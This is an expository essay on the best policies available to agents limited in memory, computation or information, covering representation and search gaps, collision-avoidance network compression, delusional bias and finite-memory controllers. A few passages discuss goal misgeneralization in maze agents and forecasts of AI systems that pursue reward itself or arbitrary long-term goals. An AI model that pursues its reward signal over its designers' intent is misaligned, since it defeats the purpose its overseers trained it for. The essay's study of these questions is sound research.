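# The best policies of limited agents: restricted policy classes, bounded optimality, and whether limits favour reward pursuit or heuristics

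## Policies, reward and the question about limited agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act from a score. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number, and tries to maximize the total of these numbers over time. Much of the theory concerns the best possible way of acting, regardless of how much memory or computation it needs. But every real agent runs on finite hardware, which may be unable to store or compute the best way of acting.

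The policy computed for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft, was too large for the computers meant to run it. The system either declares the drone clear of conflict or advises a gentle or hard turn to the left or right. Its designers computed a score for each of these five advisories at 120 million points on a grid of possible encounters, which vary in distance, angle, speeds and so on. In flight the system picks the advisory with the highest score. Even after the designers thinned out the original table of scores by a factor of 180, it takes up more than 2 GB, too much for the certified computers on existing aircraft. A list of only the best advisories would be shorter, but the sensors are imperfect, so the system needs the scores to average them over several positions the other aircraft might be in. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural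 Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table. The network takes up 2.4 MB and picks a different advisory than the table does at about 2% of the grid points.

The network cannot reproduce every table the designers might have written. At least one of the policies it can reproduce is best, but that policy may not closely approximate the ideal. It might be a set of simple rules that suit the common encounters, or a compact method for working out a good turn in any encounter. In an agent more sophisticated than a collision avoider, it might even be direct pursuit of the score. Do tight limits make a well-performing agent more likely to use one of these than another?

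### Reward, return and the optimal policy

The standard model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, called states; a set of actions; and the probabilities of each next state and reward. These probabilities are fixed and depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of an office robot that collects empty cans. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge.

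Reward is the number that scores each step. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each state it can be in. "Search when high, recharge when low" is one of the robot's six deterministic policies, since it has two options in one state and three in the other.

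Return is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 for leaving a maze is worth about 0.39 if it comes on the tenth step and 0.14 if it comes on the twentieth, so a faster route has a higher return. With $\gamma = 1$, both routes have the same return, so a designer who wants speed must encourage it in some other way, often with a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze.

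An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected return from every state. Every finite Markov decision process has at least one. Finding one for the can robot means comparing a handful of candidates, but backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, too many to fill in a table with an entry for each. The textbook chapter treats optimality as an ideal that agents can only approximate, and it names two constraints, the memory available and the computation an agent can do in a single time step.

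"Optimal" is also relative to a model of the task. Julian and colleagues found their network safer than the table it imitated. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table. The table was optimal for a grid that only approximates the problem of flying, and most encounters fall between grid points. There the table uses the nearest point, while the network interpolates smoothly between points.

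Often the agent does not receive the full state, which is called partial observability. For example, the flight controller of a small quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) may have readings of position, orientation and velocity, but not of the motors' actual speeds or the wind. The best action can then depend on what the agent saw and did earlier, as well as on the latest reading.

### Four limits

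A policy class is the set of policies that a given architecture, memory or computing budget can carry out. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a broad example for tabular problems, the class of all rules that assign one action to each state. With five advisories and 120 million grid points, that class has $5^{120{,}000{,}000}$ members, and specifying one takes about 279 million bits. The collision-avoidance network's parameters hold only about 19 million bits, so however it is trained, the network can match only a minute fraction of those policies.

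The best-in-class policy is the one with the highest expected return among those in the class. Write $V(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, and $\Pi$ for the class. The cost of the restriction, which *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) defines in the same way for assignment problems, is then

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi).$$

This difference is the representation gap. An agent can do even worse if training fails to find the best policy in the class, and that further loss is the search gap.

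A network's shape, as well as its size, affects what it can represent. Julian and colleagues first tried to fit the scores with a linear formula, but its errors were about as large as the spread of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 MB still chose the wrong advisory at more than 6% of the grid points, three times the error rate of a network about one-fortieth the size. However, the network computes a continuous function, so it blurred a sharp jump in the scores. The engineers had to remove the jump from the training data and add it back with a separate calculation.

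Agents can also be limited in what they remember. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent by a finite set of internal states, a rule that updates the internal state from the latest action and observation, and a policy that picks actions from the internal state alone. The agent cannot use information later if the update rule does not keep it. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes how a lack of memory affects a single policy that has to fly many different quadrotors without knowing their weight or thrust. The policy has to be conservative, because in any situation that would be critical for a sluggish quadrotor, it must make the move that would save that quadrotor, even when the one it is flying could have carried on with the task.

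Their own policy has only 2,084 parameters, but it carries sixteen numbers from step to step and adapts within milliseconds to the quadrotor it is flying. A linear formula applied to those numbers estimates the quadrotor's thrust-to-weight ratio quite accurately. The policy flew ten real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and used less than a tenth of the available computing power on even the smallest.

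An agent with a large network and a long memory might still be unable to make its actions depend much on the situation. *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) treats a policy as a communication channel from state to action, with a limit on how many bits the action can carry about the state. For example, a pilot on the ground might have the complete table but steer the drone over a radio link that carries one bit per step. The pilot could signal left or right, but not also how hard to turn. With no bits, the drone would have to behave the same way in every situation. According to *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the usual algorithms for this problem produce more random policies when the limit is tight and approach the optimal policy as it loosens.

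The remaining limit is time. The 2.4 MB network solved the storage problem, but its first version took fifty times as long to run as a table lookup. The system has one second between advisories and may have to handle thirty aircraft at once, which requires running the network hundreds of times. Julian and colleagues replaced the single network with 45 small ones, only one of which has to run in each situation. Storage stayed about the same, and running time fell slightly below the table's. Time limits are also the starting point for bounded optimality, a standard that compares whole programs on the same machine.

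### Three ways through a maze

Suppose every training maze has its exit on the outer edge and all its walls connected. A pressure plate on the last square before the exit gives a reward of 1. There is no discounting, and the agent has plenty of time.

One solver walks with its left hand on the wall. In mazes like these, this always leads out, and it needs no map and hardly any memory. The rule is a heuristic, which is a rule from cues to actions that takes little computation and works because of regularities in particular environments. The regularity here is that the walls are joined.

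Another solver builds a map as it goes and searches the map for a route to the exit. This is a general procedure, meaning a single method that works out good actions in many environments. The map takes memory and the search takes time, but the method does not depend on how the walls connect.

Another solver has a model of the scoring. It represents the plate as what produces the point and works out how to reach the plate. This is reward pursuit, which means choosing actions because of what the agent represents about the reward or the process that assigns it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward on the current episode, and mentions closely related types, such as an AI that pursues high reinforcement on each individual action.

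All three cross the plate and leave with a return of exactly 1. The tie depends on how the designer set the reward. If each step earned −1, every dead end the wall follower entered would lower its return, and it would match the others only in mazes where its wall runs straight to the exit.

The three solvers behave differently when the maze changes. If the exit and its plate are moved to the middle, behind walls that aren't connected to the rest, the wall follower can end up back where it started, while the other two get out. If the exit stays where it was and the plate is moved into a dead end, the route planner gets out without a point, and the solver that models the scoring heads for the plate. The wall follower gets the point only if the wall it follows leads past the plate.

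So a general procedure need not aim at reward. The route planner is general, but nothing inside it represents the plate. An agent can also pursue reward by a crude rule, such as watching a score counter and repeating whatever move last raised it. To sort a new example, one has to ask separately how the agent chooses its action and what it is aiming at. The amount of reward it collects in training may not be enough to settle either question, which is partly why the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Paul Christiano can disagree about whether reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that aim at reward.

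### What equal returns leave open

Trained networks show the same ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in mazes where the intended goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. But it may be too simple to say that the agent learned to go to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network of this kind, with 3.5 million parameters, and found that it heads for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

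Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that this can happen even when some training mazes distinguish the two goals. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the share of training mazes where going to the corner is wrong. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. If training accepts any policy with an expected return within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can accept this one. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, but it did occur in their experiments. With standard training, agents kept favouring the corner until roughly one training maze in ten had the cheese somewhere else.

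An agent's choices can be predictable even when its training reward does not determine them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a particular colour and shape, then had each agent choose between two objects, for 276 different pairs. The training reward did not settle these choices, but a single score per object predicted which object an agent would pick more often in about 90% of the held-out test pairs. The scores depended on the agent's training history, and features that mattered in a first stage of training still had some influence after a second stage with a different goal.

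The ambiguity extends to forecasts about far more capable systems. Some people expect powerful AI to pursue reward, others expect it to follow a mixture of context-dependent patterns, and others expect it to pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that all three groups can cite the fact that the AI they predict would behave in ways that training rewards.

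We can predict how a well-trained agent will act by working out what an optimal policy for its reward would do, provided that the agent's policy class contains such a policy and training finds it. If the class does not contain one, the agent may act quite differently, as the conservative quadrotor policy does, and a high return does not guarantee that it acts optimally in any particular state. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon played backgammon exceptionally well, but according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of the game's states, because many positions never arise in games against expert players.

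## The best policy a restricted class contains

The representation gap and the search gap add up to a trained agent's whole shortfall from the unrestricted optimum. If training returns the policy $\hat\pi$, the search gap is

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi) - V(\hat\pi).$$

Better training can shrink the search gap, but the representation gap stays until someone changes the agent, for instance by giving it more memory or another sensor. It is often hard to tell which gap caused a poor result, because both depend on the return of the best-in-class policy, which is usually unknown.

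### A machine that confuses two coins

Suppose a sorting machine weighs coins and drops each one into a left or right tray. Two kinds of coin have the same weight. The first kind, which makes up 70% of the coins at that weight, belongs in the left tray, and the other 30% belong in the right. The machine earns 1 for each coin it drops in the correct tray and nothing for the rest.

A machine that also measured diameter could earn 1 on every coin, which is the unrestricted optimum. The weighing machine has to treat both kinds alike. If it sends a share $p$ of these coins left, it earns $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$ per coin on average, which is highest at $p = 1$. So the best-in-class policy is "always left", which earns 0.7 and leaves a representation gap of 0.3. If training stopped at $p = 0.5$, the machine would earn 0.5, adding a search gap of 0.2.

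If the machine is moved to a town where the frequencies are 20% and 80%, "always left" earns 0.2, and the best-in-class policy becomes "always right", which earns 0.8. The machine that measures diameter needs no adjustment, because its policy was already correct for each coin.

When there is a representation gap, the best policy in the class can depend on the environment distribution even if the unrestricted optimum does not. "Always left" is a heuristic that relies on most coins of this weight being of the first kind. The best policy switches abruptly when the share of the first kind crosses 50%, but a machine that keeps its old policy after a small shift loses little. If the share falls to 49%, "always left" earns 0.49 and "always right" earns 0.51.

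Which policy is best depends on the frequencies, because "always left" does better on one kind of coin and "always right" on the other. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, point out that for any policy in a restricted class, another policy in the class usually does better in some states and worse in others. The classic result that one policy is best in every state applies to the class of all policies. To define the best policy in a restricted class, one therefore has to decide how much each state counts.

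Policies are usually compared by their value in the states where the agent starts. Naik and colleagues object that an agent running indefinitely may never return to those states. They would weight each state by how often the agent visits it, which amounts to maximizing the average reward per step.

### Guarantees that assume a good policy is in the class

A policy class is realizable for a task if it contains an optimal policy, and approximately realizable if it contains a near-optimal one. The coin sorter's class is neither. If a class contains a policy that is optimal in every state, that policy is best under any weighting of the states, so it remains best when their frequencies shift.

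Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes realizability or something stronger. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* describes a large body of work on agents that learn a model of the environment or a value function, which estimates the return from each state. All of this work assumes that the class the learner searches contains the true model or value function. Guarantees for value functions typically also require the class to be Bellman complete, which means that applying a Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function in the class. The update recomputes the value of each state by assuming that the agent takes the best action there and then collects the value of the next state. Adding one function to a Bellman complete class can destroy this property, because the update of the new function may fall outside the enlarged class. A class can therefore lose its guarantee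 when it is enlarged, even though its representation gap is no larger than before.

These assumptions are hard to justify for neural networks. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) call the training of neural network policies "inherently agnostic", meaning that the aim is to find parameters that do about as well as the network can, though the network may be unable to express an optimal policy. Guarantees for this agnostic setting compare the learner with the best policy in the class, so they bound only the search gap.

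Such guarantees can also require a great deal of data. With no further assumptions, there are classes for which getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best-in-class return takes on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\; |\Pi|,\; |\mathcal{X}|A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class and $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of states. With two actions and fifty steps, $A^H$ is already about $10^{15}$, so the learner needs either a small class or a small set of states.

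An expert can help, but perhaps only if the learner's class contains the expert's policy. Suppose the learner can ask what any action is worth if the expert takes over afterwards. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* reports that if the expert's policy is in the class, the data needed grows with only the logarithm of the number of policies (and with the numbers of actions and steps). *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) gives a case where the expert's policy is outside the class and the number of queries needed grows with the number of state-action pairs that the class's policies can reach. The best policy in the class earns exactly as much as the expert there, so the representation gap is zero. The expert's answers are still of little use, presumably because they assume the expert takes over, while the learner has to follow a different policy.

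### When actions affect which states come up

The coin sorter's choices don't affect which coin comes next, but in most tasks the agent's actions help determine the states it will face. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) studies a small example of this, taken from *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019). The agent is in a left or a right state, and at each step it goes left or right. Changing state costs 2, staying in the left state costs 1, and staying in the right state is free. The aim is to keep the total cost low, with a discount rate of 0.8. The agent starts in the left state with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the right state. It cannot tell the states apart, so its policy is a single number $\theta$, the probability of going right.

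An agent that always goes left incurs a cost of 1 at every step if it starts in the left state, for a total of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. If it starts in the right state, it incurs a cost of 2 to move and then 1 at every later step, for a total of $2 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$. Its expected cost is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 6 = 5.4$. An agent that always goes right incurs a cost of 2 once if it starts in the left state and nothing if it starts in the right state, so its expected cost is 1.2. An agent that could see its state would do no better, so the representation gap is zero.

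With time discounted in the same way, the always-left agent spends 92% of its time in the left state, and the always-right agent spends 12%. The distribution of states therefore depends on the policy. A designer who recorded the states that one policy visits, then chose the best response to that record, might end up with a policy that visits quite different states.

### Updates that leave the class

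Policy iteration, a standard way to compute an optimal policy, gets around this by improving the policy separately in every state. It works out what each action would cost if the agent took it once and then went back to its current policy, and it picks the cheapest action in each state. Suppose the current policy is always-left. The costs are then:

| Current state | Go left, then always left | Go right once, then always left |
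|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 6.8 |
| Right | 6 | 4.8 |

So the improved policy goes left in the left state and right in the right state. An agent that cannot tell the states apart cannot follow this policy. If it could, one more round of policy iteration would produce always-right, because moving from the left state to the right would now carry a total penalty of 2, compared with 5 for staying. The optimal policy is in the class, but policy iteration passes through a policy outside the class to reach it.

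Bellman updates can also go wrong by giving an action credit for later choices that the agent cannot make. Suppose the coin sorter in the first town can accept a batch of the ambiguous coins or turn it away for a fixed payment of 0.75 per coin. A Bellman update that treats the two kinds of coin as separate states gives each a value of 1, since each has a correct tray. Accepting therefore appears to be worth 1 per coin, so the machine accepts. It earns 0.7 per coin, while the best policy in the class turns the batch away and earns 0.75.

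Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) named this kind of error delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*. It affects Q-learning, a common method in which the agent estimates the value of each action in each state and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each update uses the value of the highest-rated action in the next state, even if no single setting of the network's parameters would make the agent choose all the actions used in the updates. This can make the estimates too high or too low and training unstable.

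In *ConQUR*, Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce delusional bias by penalizing the network whenever it rated another action above the one that earlier updates assumed. They also trained several networks in parallel, each using different assumptions about later actions. Their methods improved Q-learning on a variety of Atari games, in some cases dramatically, and the penalty helped even without the parallel search. So delusional bias seems to impair learning in practical training as well as in small constructed examples.

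Bhandari and Russo identify a condition that rules out the trouble with policy iteration. A class is closed under policy improvement if a round of policy iteration from any policy in the class can end at a policy in the class. They prove that in a closed class, under further technical conditions, every policy at which the gradient offers no improvement is optimal. For example, linear policies form a closed class when controlling a linear system with quadratic costs, because improving a linear policy gives another linear policy. Closure is a stronger requirement than realizability, and the two-state problem meets only realizability.

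Realizability can be enough if the task has a fixed number of steps and the agent has separate parameters for each step. The argument works backwards from the last step, where the policy must be optimal wherever the gradient vanishes. The same then holds for the step before it, and so on. The argument fails for the two-state agent because one parameter governs every step.

### A good policy that the gradient misses

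Policy gradient methods never leave the class. They change the policy's parameters a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the expected return. For the two-state agent, the expected cost works out to

$$J(\theta) = 5.4 + 7.8\,\theta - 12\,\theta^2.$$

This rises from 5.4 at always-left to a peak of about 6.7 at $\theta = 0.325$, then falls to 1.2 at always-right. A learner that starts below the peak and takes small steps drifts to always-left and stays there, with a search gap of 4.2. To do better than always-left, it would have to go right more than 65% of the time.

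DeWeese and Qu trace the wrong slope to the way the gradient treats repeated actions. Suppose the agent always goes left, and a small change makes it go right with probability $d\theta$ at each step. The chance that it goes right at two particular steps is $(d\theta)^2$, which is too small to affect the derivative. So the gradient compares always going left with going right once and then left again. From the left state, this detour costs 6.8 rather than 5, because the agent pays to enter the right state and then pays again to leave, without enjoying any free steps there. From the right state, going right once does save money, 4.8 rather than 6, but the always-left agent is rarely in the right state. With each state weighted by the agent's discounted time there, 4.6 steps on the left and 0.4 on the right, the slope is

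$$4.6 \times (6.8 - 5) + 0.4 \times (4.8 - 6) = 7.8.$$

Always-right is better than always-left and needs no more memory, computation or information, so this agent's limits do not explain why it goes left forever. An agent's behaviour is evidence about the best policy in its class only if there is some reason to think that training found that policy.

Sherman and colleagues rely on a weaker condition than closure, called variational gradient dominance. It requires that

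$$\text{shortfall from best-in-class} \;\le\; \nu \times \text{largest first-order improvement within the class} + \varepsilon_{\text{vgd}}.$$

Under this condition, a policy that is much worse than the best in the class must have a clear downhill direction, up to an error $\varepsilon_{\text{vgd}}$. *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation* (2025) shows that closure implies the condition under suitable assumptions, but that the reverse is false. The condition can hold even in classes that are not realizable. In the two-state problem, the always-left policy has a shortfall of 4.2 and no downhill direction, so the error must be at least 4.2, and the guarantee holds even if the learner stays at that policy.

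To see whether the condition is realistic, Sherman and colleagues estimated $\nu$ while training networks on two simple control tasks and on small versions of Space Invaders and Breakout. The estimates stayed moderate and fell to about 1 or below as training converged. However, the researchers measured each policy's shortfall from the best value reached in its own training run, so the estimates would not show whether the run had missed a much better policy in the class.

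### Following one policy for several steps

DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to make the agent stick with a choice for longer. They treat a random policy as a lottery over deterministic ones, in this case always-left and always-right. The agent draws one, follows it for $k$ steps, then draws again. With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary random policy. With larger $k$, the gradient reflects what happens when the agent goes right several times in a row.

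From the left state, going right $k$ times and then always left has a cost of $2 + 6 \times 0.8^k$, which is 6.8 for $k = 1$, 5.84 for $k = 2$ and 5.07 for $k = 3$. Three steps right are still slightly worse than staying left, which has a cost of 5, but they now save enough from the right state to outweigh the difference. The slope at always-left is 7.8 for $k = 1$, about 1.1 for $k = 2$ and about −1.1 for $k = 3$, so a learner that starts at always-left can improve by going right more often when $k = 3$.

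DeWeese and Qu prove a general guarantee. Let $g_{\max}$ be the largest possible size of a single step's cost. Wherever the $k$-step method gets stuck, a deterministic policy drawn from the final lottery has an expected cost at most

$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\, g_{\max}$$

above that of the best deterministic policy in the class. The bound shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows, and it does not require the class to be realizable. But it can be very loose. In the two-state problem it equals $80 \times 0.8^k$, or about 41 at $k = 3$, although no policy there can cost more than 10. The bound does not rule out getting stuck at always-left until $k = 14$, even though $k = 3$ is enough to escape.

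The guarantee also needs strong assumptions. The learner must be free to choose any lottery over the deterministic policies in its class, and the expected cost must be a smooth function of the lottery's probabilities. In the simplest version, every deterministic policy has its own probability. An agent with two actions and twenty distinguishable observations has $2^{20}$ such policies, or about a million, and a large neural network has far more. The gradient also takes more computation as $k$ grows. In the limit, the method amounts to running every deterministic policy from start to finish and comparing the results.

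How large $k$ needs to be depends on how long a better policy takes to bring more reward. In another of DeWeese and Qu's examples, two agents each hold a number, 0 or 1, and see only their own. They receive a reward of 3 per step when both choose 0 and 10 when both choose 1, and an agent that changes its number incurs a penalty of 5. Their expected return is 24.2 if both always choose 0 and 95.8 if both always choose 1. Agents following the ordinary gradient can get stuck at the worse policy, but three-step commitments are enough to escape it. A similar problem with two agents on either side of a wall requires seven-step commitments. A designer who does not already know the better policy may have little basis for choosing $k$.

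Unrestricted classes can have search gaps too. DeWeese and Qu also describe an agent that sees its position in a row of seven squares and can follow any policy. It starts in the middle, with a small reward at the left end and a much larger one at the right end, beyond two costly squares. Always going left earns 7.29 and always going right earns 140.67, but a search that follows the ordinary gradient can get stuck at the always-left policy. That policy never visits the squares on the right, and a single step towards them only adds cost.

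### Why the best mixture is hard to find

For some restricted classes, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy unless P = NP. In *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in Markov Decision Processes*, Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that is given several ready-made policies. At every step it draws one of them at random, with fixed probabilities, and takes the action that policy recommends. The task is to choose the probabilities. Banijamali and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice achieves a given expected cost. An efficient algorithm for this could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently, including many scheduling and routing problems for which no efficient algorithm is known. Approximating the best choice of probabilities to arbitrary accuracy is also NP-hard.

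The proof reduces a known hard problem to choosing the best mixture of policies. The problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no lines between them. Banijamali and colleagues build a task with one ready-made policy for each point. The agent draws one point and then another, possibly the same one, and incurs a loss of 1 if the two are identical or joined by a line. A theorem by Motzkin and Straus implies that the lowest achievable probability of a loss is $1/s$, where $s$ is the size of the largest set without lines. The agent can achieve this by spreading its probability evenly over such a set. Computing the expected loss of the best mixture would therefore reveal $s$, and computing $s$ is NP-hard.

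With five points in a ring, for example, the largest set of points with no lines between them has two points, and the best mixture is penalised half the time. An agent that always used the same ready-made policy would draw the same point twice and be penalised every time. So the best policy in a restricted class may have to be random, and it can be considerably better than the best deterministic policy, which is the benchmark in DeWeese and Qu's guarantee. An unrestricted agent could look at the first point, choose a different point that is not joined to it, and never be penalised.

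Restricting the policy class can also make the best policy harder to find, even when it leaves far fewer policies to choose from. When every policy is allowed, standard algorithms find an optimal one in time polynomial in the number of states, because they can improve the action in each state separately. A mixture uses the same probabilities in every state, so a change that helps in one can hurt in another.

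NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some mixtures are much easier to optimize. Banijamali and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes close to the best mixture when the ready-made policies spend much of their time in the same states. It searches over combinations of the policies' visit frequencies instead of over the mixing probabilities. They illustrate its limits with a queue in which one policy serves customers slowly and another quickly. Mixing the two can produce a wide range of intermediate speeds. But the slow policy mostly sees long queues and the fast one short queues, so they rarely visit the same states, and the algorithm can produce only policies that resemble one or the other.

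## What limited memory and limited information do to the best policy

The two-state agent above could not tell its states apart, but this did not reduce its reward, because going right was best in both. If the best action had differed between the states, the agent would have received much less reward. When the best action depends on the state, an agent has to find out or remember which state it is in, and limits on memory or information can prevent this.

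### Two states that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, gives an example with two states that look identical to the agent. Action A is right in the first state and action B in the second. The right action earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action incurs an equally large penalty and leaves the agent where it is. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount rate is 0.9, and the agent is equally likely to start in either state.

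An agent that could see its state would earn 1 at every step, for a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation, which never changes here, so the agent has to use the same action probabilities at every step. If it always chooses A and starts in the first state, it earns 1 and then loses 1 at every later step, for a return of $1 - 9 = -8$. If it starts in the second state, its return is −10. The average over the two starting states is −9.

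Tossing a coin at each step does much better, with an expected return of 0. An agent that chooses A with probability $p$ has an expected return of $-9(2p-1)^2$, so the coin toss is the best memoryless policy. The best policy in the class was also random for the ring of five points.

An agent with one bit of memory can do far better by alternating between A and B. After choosing A, it is always in the second state, because either A was right and moved it there or A was wrong and it was there already. So it should choose B next, and after B it should choose A. Only its first action is a guess, so its expected return is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. More memory would not help, because the agent has no way to know which state it starts in.

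| Agent | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Sees its state | 10 |
| Remembers its last action and alternates | 9 |
| Has no memory and tosses a coin | 0 |
| Has no memory and always takes the same action | −9 |

All these differences grow in proportion to the reward, so an agent that confuses just two states can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect the performance of reinforcement learning to decline only gradually as states become harder to tell apart.

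Because the last action determines the state here, the alternating agent can be correctly described either as following a fixed pattern that happens to suit this environment or as keeping perfect track of its state. With so little memory, there may be no difference between a heuristic and a model of the situation.

States that look the same also cause errors in some learning methods. TD(0), a standard method for estimating values, adjusts the value of each observation towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next observation. Suppose two corridors lead to rooms that look the same, but only one room reliably gives a reward of 2. As Singh and colleagues explain, TD(0) gives both corridors the same value, because both lead to the same observation with no reward on the way. Averaging the total reward over whole runs avoids this error.

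### Controllers with a finite memory

The bounded agents that Abel and colleagues define by a finite set of internal states are also called finite-state controllers. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) defines a $B$-bit controller for partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) as one with at most $2^B$ memory states. It measures the unavoidable loss from finite memory as a representation gap relative to an agent that has the same sensors but remembers everything. In the example above, this gap is 9 for a controller with no memory and zero for a one-bit controller.

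An agent that remembered everything could work out a belief, meaning a probability for each state given all it has seen and done. The belief is all the agent needs to know about the past to choose well. But beliefs can vary continuously, so storing them exactly may take more memory than any finite controller has.

The agent therefore has to choose what to keep. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* includes a case where a statistic that the agent updates at each step is optimal, but a sliding window of its most recent observations that uses the same amount of memory is not. For example, suppose a robot passes a sign that shows which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. It can store the direction in one bit and leave that bit unchanged until the junction. If it instead stores its last ten observations, it will have lost the direction by the time it arrives.

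Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so finding the best controller can be hard even when the controller is tiny. But *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites experiments by Loch and Singh in which Sarsa(λ), a method more oriented towards total reward than TD(0)-style updates are, often found very good memoryless policies. The problems people want to solve may often be easier than the worst case.

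More memory can make the search for a good policy harder or easier. According to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent with unlimited memory can get its chance of reaching a goal arbitrarily close to 1. If the agent has a small fixed memory, the problem is NP-complete. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) gives an example in which more memory makes the search easier. A blind agent, which receives no observations, may be in any of several environments. Its best policy is to pick one of several action sequences at random and follow it, and it never needs more sequences than there are environments. If the agent has more memory states than there are environments, finding a good policy is NP-complete. With fewer states, the problem can be as hard as deciding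 whether a set of polynomial inequalities has a solution, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

### Telling two coins apart

In a few tasks, we know exactly how much each additional memory state improves performance. Suppose an agent watches endless tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. The two biases are equally likely beforehand, and after each toss the agent guesses which one the coin has. An agent that could count heads and tails without limit would eventually be right almost every time.

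Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest error rate that an agent with $m$ memory states can approach in the long run. When the two hypotheses are equally likely, it is

$$\frac{1}{1 + g^{(m-1)/2}}.$$

Here $g$ measures how informative the evidence can be. Heads is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ times as likely with the first coin as with the second, and tails is $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ times as likely. These numbers are likelihood ratios, and $g$ is the larger divided by the smaller, or 2.25. The lowest possible error rate is then 0.40 with two memory states, 0.165 with five and 0.038 with nine.

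With two states, the agent can do no better than remember the last toss. With more, it can use a counter that goes up one state after heads and down one after tails, and stays put if it is already at the end. The agent guesses the first coin in the upper half and the second in the lower half, and guesses at random in the middle. This is a sensible rule, but it is well short of the best:

| Memory states | Error rate of the plain counter | Lowest achievable |
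|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.275 | 0.165 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.038 |

An agent using the plain counter makes too many of its guesses from the middle states. With five states, a guess made in an end state is wrong 16.5% of the time, compared with 31% in the states next to the ends and 50% in the middle. The agent would make fewer errors if it guessed only from the end states, but the plain counter is in them less than half the time.

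Hellman and Cover solve this by making the agent less likely to leave the end states. If the agent is in the top state and sees tails, it moves down only with some small probability, such as 1 in 100. If it is in the bottom state and sees heads, it moves up with the same small probability. Since this slows departures from both ends equally, the agent still spends about five times as long at the correct end as at the wrong one, but it now spends hardly any time in between. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) calls the modification ingenious and describes it as moving probability to the states where an error is less likely.

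Making the exit probability smaller always brings the error rate closer to 0.165, so there is no best exit probability. Setting it to zero is much worse, because the agent would then stay forever at whichever end it reached first. If it started in the middle, it would be wrong 31% of the time.

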